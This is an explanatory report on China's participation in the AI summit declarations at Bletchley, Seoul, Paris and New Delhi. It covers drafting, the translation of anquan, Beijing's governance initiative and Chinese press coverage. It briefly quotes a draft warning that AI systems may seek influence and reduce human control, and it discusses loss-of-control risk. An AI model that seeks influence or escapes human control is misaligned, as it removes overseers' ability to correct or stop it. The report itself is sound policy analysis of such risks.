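# China and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

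## The summits, their texts and China's position before them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence and governments endorse a joint text. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in May 2024, partly in Seoul and partly by video. France and India chaired the third, in Paris, in February 2025, and India held the fourth, in New Delhi, in February 2026. China endorsed the main text at every meeting except Seoul, where its name appears on none of the texts that governments adopted.

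At Bletchley, China joined the other governments in declaring that the most advanced AI systems had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". British officials had drafted the declaration. One signature is not enough to establish how far Beijing will endorse such warnings when others write them, but the later summits provide more cases.

### How the series began

The UK government announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, a week after dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government said the meeting would consider the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them together. It referred to "key countries" and "likeminded allies", which left unclear whether China would be invited. According to *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the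 Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government later confirmed that it would invite China, to cooperate on the national security threats that AI poses.

Bletchley and Seoul each had a ministers' session for a wide group of countries and a leaders' session for a smaller one, and the sessions produced different texts. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the Seoul hosts reused the British guest list and, like the British, invited China only to the ministers' session. At the Seoul summit, the leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and the ministers met in person the next day.

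The agenda widened with each summit. Bletchley was about safety. The hosts in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

### How a summit text comes about

The host drafts the declaration, sends it to the invited governments for comment, and settles the wording. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that a British draft dated 16 October 2023 went to the Bletchley attendees and that officials aimed to fix the final wording by 25 October, a week before the opening. Gale and Xing (2023), in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, wrote that governments had agreed the statement before the summit began.

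A declaration's wording can change considerably at the comment stage. The British draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The adopted version, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention systems seeking influence and refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The two versions do not show who asked for the change. For Paris, the EU's member states received a near-final text on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. That text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX countries" in its first line in place of the number of participants.

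To "sign" or "endorse" such a text means only that the host lists the government as a party. No parliament ratifies the text and it creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores it can expect others to quote it in criticism. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, notes that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) likewise describe the Paris and New Delhi texts as non-binding.

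The declarations also list countries differently. The British printed the names at the end of the Bletchley declaration, under the words "The countries represented were". The Seoul ministers named themselves in their opening sentence. The Bletchley heading does not distinguish the countries that attended from those that agreed, but in this case they were the same. According to Gale and Xing, the British science department told reporters that every nation present had signed.

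Hosts also issue texts in their own name. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain alone, as chair. If a warning appears only in such a text, that does not show that China accepted it.

### What a missing name can mean

A government's absence from a list can have three causes, and they tell an observer very different things.

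China may be missing from a declaration because the host did not invite it. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders agreed to the declaration in the name of ten countries and the European Union. China was not invited to that session, so its absence reflects the hosts' choice and is not evidence of Beijing's opinion of the text. Access was also an issue at Bletchley. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) reported the view of the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, that it might not be appropriate for China to join some of the sessions. Even so, a country could attend a session without being publicly listed. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported that China's representative did attend closed-door meetings on the second day, though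 nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time.

A government may also be absent from the list of signatories because it was invited and declined to sign. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reports the clearest example in the series, in which the United States and the United Kingdom took part in the Paris summit but did not sign. Such a refusal is some evidence of a government's views, but it does not show which passage the government objected to, because governments accept or reject a summit text as a whole. Readers cannot tell from the list whether a government refused over a paragraph on trade, the United Nations or catastrophic risk.

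The last possibility is that no answer arrived in time. Lists of signatories stay open after a summit ends. India counted 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the event. The initial absence of these four governments did not mean that they opposed the declarations.

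Determining why a country's name is missing from a statement requires evidence from outside the text, namely the guest list, what the country's officials said, and whether its name appeared later. Without that evidence, a missing name does not show whether the country was willing to sign. This caution matters most for the Seoul ministers' statement, because China was invited to the session but is not named in the statement.

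### Frontier AI, loss of control and the word *anquan*

Three terms recur in the texts and in the arguments about them. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and those that may exceed them. The governments at Bletchley also included some specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm. "Loss of control" is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot correct or stop it. "Catastrophic-risk language" is any statement in a text that AI could cause mass harm or escape human control. Appeals for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI do not count, because a government can make them without accepting that either outcome is possible.

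The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to work out from context which one a speaker means. Sheehan explains that this makes it hard to distinguish the extreme dangers that "AI safety" suggests in English from the much wider field the Chinese term covers, which includes the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant.

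Because of this gap, two governments could both promise "AI safety testing", each in its own language, and have different tests in mind. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan writes that these were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. An English reader who saw them called "safety evaluations" might instead picture a test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

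The ambiguity of *anquan* matters most in labels such as "AI safety" and "safe AI", and less where a text describes the danger specifically. A sentence about catastrophic harm, or about people being unable to stop a machine, keeps most of its meaning in either language, whatever *anquan* is taken to cover. A specific description of harm is therefore better evidence of what China has accepted than the word "safety", however often it appears.

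### What China had said by October 2023

Chinese officials had talked about control of AI before Britain wrote its draft. For years, senior Communist Party leaders had used a stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". From its context, Sheehan takes the phrase to be more about national security and China's sovereign control of the technology than about how AI systems behave. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that called more specifically for ensuring that AI is always under human control. These norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's view.

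China's strongest official statement of the period came at the United Nations in July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then its ambassador there, told the Security Council that countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and that humanity must keep the ability to press a "stop button" at critical moments. The quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American AI research institute. MIRI compiled the memo to demonstrate China's willingness to coordinate, so the selection favors evidence of that willingness, but it cites the Chinese mission's record of the speech. Zhang's remarks, which no foreign host had drafted, come close to catastrophic-risk language by the definition above.

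Three months later China set out its principles in full. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two days after the date of the British draft for Bletchley. He was speaking in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries participating in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is short and consists almost entirely of recommendations to other countries. Four of its themes matter for the summits.

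Beijing acknowledges "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and calls for testing and assessment based on risk level, with different rules for each tier. It asks states to work together against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised crime, and major countries to be prudent with military AI. The text gives no estimate of how bad the harm could be, and contains neither the word "catastrophic" nor any term for frontier AI.

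The Initiative calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This echoes the ministry committee's 2021 norm but now has Xi's authority behind it, which is why Sheehan treats the Initiative as a step up. Yet the clause appears in a list of good engineering practices, between the accuracy of data and the traceability of systems, and the Initiative does not describe what would happen if that control were lost. A reader can infer a fear of losing control from the clause, but a government that signs a text explicitly stating the danger goes further than the Initiative does.

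Beijing is far more explicit about equal rights, saying that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should be able to develop and use AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the obvious target is American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The objection to exclusive groups is also relevant to the summits, where the hosts restricted some sessions to a smaller group.

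The last theme is the United Nations. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, and wants developing countries to have more voice in it. This commitment does not include a proposal for a particular body with particular powers. Still, China clearly prefers the UN, which is a different kind of forum from a summit whose host picks the guests and writes the draft.

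The official English version illustrates the *anquan* problem. The Foreign Ministry's translators use "security" throughout and never "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses "safety" throughout and "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity".

### The Chinese bodies that deal with the summits

The two ministries that matter most are the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds and oversees research. China's delegate to Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, was a vice-minister there who had earlier researched AI at a leading Chinese university. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles China's international position. It promoted the Initiative on the day of Xi's speech in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's UN mission sent the text to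 the Secretary-General with *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

The division of labour is loose. Gale and Xing report that Wu, the science official, presented the Initiative at the first plenary at Bletchley and asked for the Global South to have more say in AI governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, wrote the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. It also released the Initiative, according to IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a digest from an association of privacy professionals. Sheehan observes that several parts of the Chinese state compete for leadership on AI governance. A statement by one of them is therefore weaker evidence of settled policy than a text that Xi has announced.

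### The texts and China's action on each

| Date | Text | China's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Statement on safety testing, Bletchley leaders' session | Not a party; the host did not ask it to sign |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent | Not a party; the hosts did not invite it to the leaders' session |
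| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended the ministers' session; not among the governments named |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed |
| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed |

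## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China signed

The Bletchley Declaration is a little over a thousand words long, and most of them concern opportunity, inclusion and cooperation. The governments put almost everything they said about extreme danger in the fourth paragraph. The exact wording of that paragraph largely determines what China accepted by signing.

### The paragraph on danger

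The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. It gives no figure for computing power or test scores, so the standard rises each time a company releases a better model.

In late 2023 this probably made the warning easier for China to accept. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) cited Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies China's technological capabilities, as saying that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Ernie Bot, the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, even on prompts in Chinese. If China's answer to ChatGPT was behind, the models that worried the governments were mostly American. This is an inference from the definition, and China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, did not make this argument in his reported remarks.

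The governments then named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of "substantial risks". Alignment is the field's term for getting an AI system to pursue what people meant it to pursue. The wording about control could cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that nobody can stop. The signatories acknowledged that a system might act against human intent, but not that people might be unable to stop it, so the clause does not describe loss of control. They explained that they were worried because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict.

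The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. The list is open-ended but does not include weapons or military uses of AI. Of these risks, disinformation was closest to what Chinese regulators already policed under their rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

The declaration became famous for the sentence in which the governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attributed it to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". Because this warning covers unintentional harm, a signatory cannot later claim to have warned only about terrorists and criminals. The sentence gives no probability, date or scale, and does not mention human extinction.

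The governments were also careful to call only "deepening our understanding" of frontier AI's risks, and of the actions that might address them, urgent, not the actions themselves. Oddly, they were firmer about ordinary problems such as bias and privacy, affirming "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

The word "catastrophic" came from Britain, the summit's host. Milligan and Deutsch reported on 19 October that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was pushing countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the word remained in the text after the comment stage. It is unclear whether China reviewed the word before the text was settled. British officials wanted the wording settled by 25 October, and they publicly confirmed China's acceptance of the invitation only on 26 October. China may have seen the draft well before that, or it may have joined a text that others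 had finished, but in either case it could have declined to sign.

### What the signatories undertook to do

The Bletchley Declaration contains very few operational commitments, meaning stated intentions to do something that others can check, such as testing models or sharing evaluation data.

| Undertaking | Words that loosen it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate to identify, understand and act on frontier risks | "as appropriate" | Whether governments met; the text sets no amount of cooperation |
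| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | None | Little; the text sets no deadline and requires no publication |
| Build national policies based on risk, with evaluation metrics and testing tools | "respective"; "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Whether a country adopted some policy; the text sets no minimum content |
| Encourage developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities | "context-appropriate" | Almost nothing; the companies were not parties |
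| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | "internationally inclusive" | Whether a network appeared; the text names no members, budget or date |
| Sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research | "inclusive" | Almost nothing |
| Meet again in 2024 | "look forward to" | Whether the meeting took place |

Only the last row has a date, and there the governments expressed a hope rather than a commitment. The declaration describes safety testing as a responsibility of the companies that build frontier systems. No government promised to test models or to require anyone else to test them.

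*China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023), a CNBC report republished by NBC DFW, described the summit's proposals as a commitment to seek agreement on standards, without policy steps. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer at the Indian technology company Wipro, told CNBC that she hoped the next summit would give the commitments "real teeth". The summit's other products included a scientific report and a separate statement on safety testing the next day, but neither is part of the declaration that China signed.

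### What suited Beijing in the text, and what did not

Much of the Bletchley Declaration matches what China had been asking for. In it, the governments wanted to bridge the "digital divide", help developing countries build AI capacity, and "address the development gap". The declaration states twice that approaches to risk could vary with national circumstances and legal frameworks, which protects any government that wants to regulate in its own way. It also refers four times to "existing international fora", which leaves room for the United Nations without committing anyone to it.

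The declaration mentions human rights three times, once alongside "fundamental freedoms", and also lists privacy, fairness and transparency among the matters that need attention. The wording is mild enough that a government can sign it without changing anything. The signatories welcomed international efforts to protect human rights and recognised that the subject "needs to be addressed", but they didn't describe any practice as a violation. China might still have been expected to resist these references. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was using its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in the international agreements it signs.

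The declaration leaves out China's sharper demands, with no mention of export controls, a right of every country to develop AI, or open-source models. China signed even though the text omitted these main points and contained a warning written by Britain, which suggests that it did not expect anything in return for accepting the warning.

### The British invitation

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, told the Carnegie Council that experts and policymakers in Britain were debating in the summer of 2023 whether China should attend the Bletchley summit. Concordia had published an English-language survey of Chinese work on AI safety, which it thought was especially important during that debate.

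The loudest opposition came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him in late October asking him to withdraw China's invitation. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she was "deeply disturbed" by it. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, from the trade site Telecoms.com, quotes another part of the letter, in which Truss argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She pointed out that Oliver Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, and she thought the same concerns should have ruled out inviting China.

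Truss also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, The Independent reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance towards China "smells of appeasement".

Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Dowden confirmed the same morning that Beijing had accepted the invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). But that afternoon Sunak said he could not be sure with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, 2023).

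There is less evidence that Britain's allies objected. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records that Truss stressed the need to work with allies, but that was her own argument, not an allied government's complaint. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, shared the opening stage with Wu. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, openly favoured including China, saying that "for the really big global catastrophic risks, we need to have China on board". Restricting some sessions to like-minded countries may have made China's presence easier for allies to accept, though this is a guess.

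China sent a vice-minister, a respectable but not a high level of representation. Raimondo and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, were both full cabinet members, and Vice-President Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also attended. Donelan still called the Chinese officials' attendance a "massive" gesture.

Wu's public interest in AI had been mainly in what it could do for the economy. In a speech in Beijing that summer, covered in CSIS's entry *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, he suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution" and change labour, production and business models.

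### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Before the meeting, China Daily, citing Chinese state television, reported that Wu would promote the Global AI Governance Initiative and reflect the concerns of the Global South. He did both at the opening session on 1 November.

The state news agency Xinhua reported China's position in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The Chinese delegation said that AI governance bears on "the fate of all of humanity". It urged countries to develop AI for good, strengthen the management and control of technological risks, cooperate on the basis of mutual respect and equality, and give equal weight to development and security. It also said China was willing to help form an international mechanism "with universal participation". Only 28 countries were invited to the summit, so this looks like polite criticism of the format, although the delegation also called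 the summit an important platform for dialogue.

Reuters recorded more specific remarks in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), its report for the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. Wu called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels and added, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." Both points come from the Initiative, the second almost word for word. Coulter, Sandle and James, also of Reuters, quoted him as saying that countries of any size "have equal rights to develop and use AI" and reported his call for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms.

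Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall that these last two remarks hinted at tension with the United States. He read "equal rights" as a reference to American limits on chip exports. He said that open release helps China, while some in the West were moving away from it for fear that people would misuse the most powerful models. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also defended open source. Tang (2023), in *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety*, quoted him as saying, "We shouldn't discard open source upfront."

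Xinhua's account omits the sentence on human control, the proposal for risk-based testing and the appeal for open source. Its readers therefore missed Wu's clearest remark about danger and one of his more pointed disagreements with Western policy. Nothing in the reported parts of the speech goes as far as the declaration. Wu spoke of risk and control, but no report quotes him using the word "catastrophic".

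### How Chinese outlets presented the signature

The UK government wanted China's agreement to be widely known. Its *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) named China in its opening lines and quoted the declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm. Coverage in Chinese outlets varied much more.

Xinhua did not repeat the sentence or mention the declaration at all. This is weak evidence of discomfort, because Xinhua also left out Wu's line on human control, which Xi Jinping had endorsed two weeks earlier in the Initiative and which cannot have been embarrassing. The agency may just have written a short account of what the delegation wanted.

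The evidence for the Ministry of Science and Technology is indirect. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) noted that the ministry had put Wu's speech on its website the same day. The passage Global Times took from the speech was about dialogue, participation and consensus, and did not mention catastrophe. Tang's article in Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper, reported the signing and gave the definition of frontier AI almost in full, but stopped before the sentence on catastrophic harm. It did include Jourová's remark about "catastrophic risks", so the newspaper could evidently print the word when a foreign official used it to argue for China's presence.

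Gale and Xing (2023) wrote in the China Daily article *Countries pledge AI safety cooperation at UK summit* that the countries would work to contain "potential risks". They left out the declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm, but they do not seem to have been squeamish about the subject, since they reported that some scientists feared for "humanity's very existence" and quoted Elon Musk on the possibility that AI might decide to eradicate people.

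The strongest wording came from Global Times, a nationalist newspaper in the Communist Party's media group. Its English report began by saying that China and other countries had signed a declaration that AI poses "catastrophic risk to humanity". This goes beyond the declaration, in which the governments spoke only of a potential for catastrophic harm. The paper then used the event to praise China's approach to regulation and attack Western governments. Qin An, an expert on cybersecurity governance, complained to the paper that like-minded countries were forming a "small circle" against China.

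The Chinese edition gave readers a milder account. About ten days later, Cui and Chen (2023) published *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, under a headline about whether the declaration can prevent a "mutiny" by intelligent machines. They quoted its opening words on opportunity and wrote that misuse and control problems could cause "huge risks" (*juda fengxian*), but did not quote the sentence on catastrophic harm.

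Cui and Chen shortened the control clause to a phrase that means roughly "unintentional control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told them this referred to AI "hallucination", in which a model trained on flawed data produces new errors that people believe. Hallucination is a real problem, but it is very different from a system escaping human direction. Their example for the "mutiny" was an industrial robot in South Korea that had killed a worker after failing to distinguish him from a box of produce.

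Chinese readers could find the full warning. An unsigned article reposted by Redian News (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation had co-signed the declaration. It quoted the sentence with *zainanxing*, the ordinary Chinese word for "catastrophic", and then gave a complete translation. The article credits CCTV News, the British government's website and other sources, but does not show which source supplied which passage, so it is not proof that state television broadcast the sentence.

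In the Chinese translation, the control clause reads "unexpected control problems consistent with human intent", which is close to the opposite of the English. The translator also changed the description of narrow systems, from capabilities that "cause harm" to capabilities that cause *anquan* problems, but translated "catastrophic" accurately.

The official account of the delegation's work did not include the warning, and a newspaper that put it in the first line for foreign readers used a weaker phrase for readers in China. But these few articles do not support a claim that Beijing hid what it had signed.

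### What Chinese scientists signed

Two documents published in the week before the summit gave the views of individual scientists, not the Chinese state. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. A statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house in England, followed five days later. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants called for research and policies to prevent "unacceptable risks" from advanced AI.

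The scientists signed for themselves, and nothing they wrote committed the Chinese government. Drexel told Henshall that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he "wouldn't be surprised" if the scientists had cleared the paper with officials first. If he is right, officials were willing to let prominent scientists voice such fears abroad, though this would not show that the officials shared them.

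Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on the national expert committee on AI governance, attended the summit by invitation. He told Cui and Chen that he hoped 40 or more countries would come the next year. He also said that only the United Nations was really suitable for inclusive global governance, which was also his government's position.

### Why China signed

Analysts at the time offered four main reasons, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

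China's own statements best support the explanation that it wanted a place at the first meeting. State media announced in advance that Wu would use the summit to promote the Initiative, and the delegation afterwards described the summit as a valuable platform. Li Zonghui, a Chinese scholar of AI law, told Global Times that people would look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance. China also had few alternatives among the groups then writing rules, and the G7 countries had announced their own AI code of conduct without it on 30 October. This explains why China attended, but a government can attend a summit without signing anything. The idea that Beijing signed because it might otherwise lose later invitations is reasonable, but it is an inference.

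China may also have signed because Xi and President Joe Biden were expected to meet later that month. Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that the declaration was the first international agreement both countries had signed since one on Arctic fishing in 2018. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called cooperation on AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the two leaders. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, noted that after the leaders met on 15 November, both governments reported plans for talks on AI, and that the Chinese put AI first among the areas of cooperation.

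The timing fits, but it does not show that China signed the declaration with the meeting in mind. Relations were also tense. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions on 17 October, and China's foreign ministry had accused it of violating the principles of a market economy. Drexel described American policy as "something close to economic war" and thought that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley was missing the larger picture.

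Genuine concern is the explanation that matters most for judging later warnings, and it is the hardest to establish. The fears of Yao and his colleagues are on record, as is the July 2023 statement by China's UN ambassador about risks beyond human control, but the record contains no document that connects either to the decision to sign. Singer (2024), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, cites stronger evidence of official concern in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, including calls by Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi for measures against loss of human control. But the concern Singer describes grew after Bletchley. This evidence makes it more plausible that some officials already took the warning seriously in 2023, but it cannot show that this is why China signed.

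Drexel also suggested less flattering motives. Taking part in safety discussions might give China time to work on its own AI. And if Chinese leaders came to believe that export controls had made it impossible to match American progress, they might favour strict international rules to slow the Americans down. He offered both as possibilities and cited no documents.

The remaining explanation is that signing required little of China, which anyone can verify by reading the declaration. China took on no duty to test, disclose or stop anything. Truss had warned that Beijing would not abide by what it agreed, but the text contained almost nothing for it to break. This explanation's weakness is that it applies equally to Kenya, Chile and every other signatory. It removes a reason to refuse, but China still needed a reason to sign, and its own statements best support the wish for a seat at the table.

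## The leaders' texts at Bletchley and Seoul, which China was not asked to sign

On 2 November 2023, the day after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Rishi Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of leaders and AI companies that produced an agreement on testing new models. Six months later, leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science. China is not a party to any of these texts. They go further than the Bletchley Declaration on practical cooperation, but none of them repeats its warning of catastrophic harm. The hosts decided who came to the leaders' sessions, so they are at least partly responsible for China's absence. The evidence for this is stronger for Seoul than for Bletchley.

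### The testing statement at Bletchley

Britain published the result of the second day as a "chair's statement", a text that a host normally issues alone, but this one lists its participants. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with a group of companies, none of them Chinese: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

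The day before, the governments had left safety testing to the companies. The smaller group recognised that governments had an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. The tests would cover harmful capabilities, especially those that affect national security and public safety. The governments also planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be released, if this was safe, and to work towards common testing methods.

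Sunak described the statement on testing more forcefully than its text warrants. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies had tested new models, and that "like-minded governments" would now work with them on testing before release. The UK Government called this "state-led testing" in its Chair's Summary. But in the statement, the governments promised only to see that external evaluations happen, under their own laws, and to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances". The statement does not include the companies' commitments. These appear in the Chair's Summary and in a minister's report to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which records that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

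Britain's main contribution was its new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States was setting up one of its own. The two institutes made the testing plan more practicable, since without them few governments would have had anyone able to evaluate a model.

### The same parties in Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU are parties to the Bletchley testing statement and the two Seoul leaders' texts. The Australian Government's copy of the Seoul texts lists them for both the declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The last column below shows the founding members of the network of safety institutes that grew out of the annex.

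| Party | Bletchley testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Institute network, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
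| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

The leaders' group is the G7 and the EU, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Attendance alone does not explain the match, because the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* notes that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". The hosts could evidently add a government to the text without its leader joining the call.

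### What the leaders added to the Bletchley Declaration

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and said they would nurture networks between them. They also wanted to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The text China had signed at Bletchley mentioned human rights but not democratic values or the rule of law.

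China might have found another passage at least as awkward, in which the leaders said they would continue to support the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the G7's code for AI developers. Signing the Seoul Declaration would have meant endorsing rules that a group of rich democracies had written for itself. But the leaders also welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that had passed by consensus, which Beijing could hardly have objected to.

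The Statement of Intent is about the institutes' work. The version published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), opens by acknowledging the Bletchley testing statement, and so explicitly links the two leaders' sessions. The leaders based their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". They might cooperate by sharing information about what models can do and where they fail, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets. They hoped to form an international network "among key partners".

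These are slightly closer to operational commitments than most of what China signed at Bletchley. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* points out that the leaders set no specific goals or mechanisms and listed only what cooperation "may include".

The leaders wrote very little about danger. The testing statement mentions "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and the Seoul Declaration refers to a "broad range of risks". Neither of the Seoul leaders' texts describes people losing control of an AI system. The more specific warnings came from the ministers who met the next day. China's absence from the leaders' texts therefore cannot show that it was retreating from the warning it accepted at Bletchley.

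### Whether the hosts invited China

For Seoul, the best evidence comes from briefings that the South Korean presidential office gave on 20 May 2024, the day before the session. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that "China was not invited to the leaders' session" but that it had confirmed an official would attend the ministers' session. In the Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, an official explained that China was not invited because the hosts had discussed the invitation "mainly among those who attended last year's summit".

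This explanation is odd, because China had attended the Bletchley summit the year before. It makes sense only if the official meant the leaders' session on the second day at Bletchley. If so, South Korea adopted Britain's guest list and raised no objection of its own to China.

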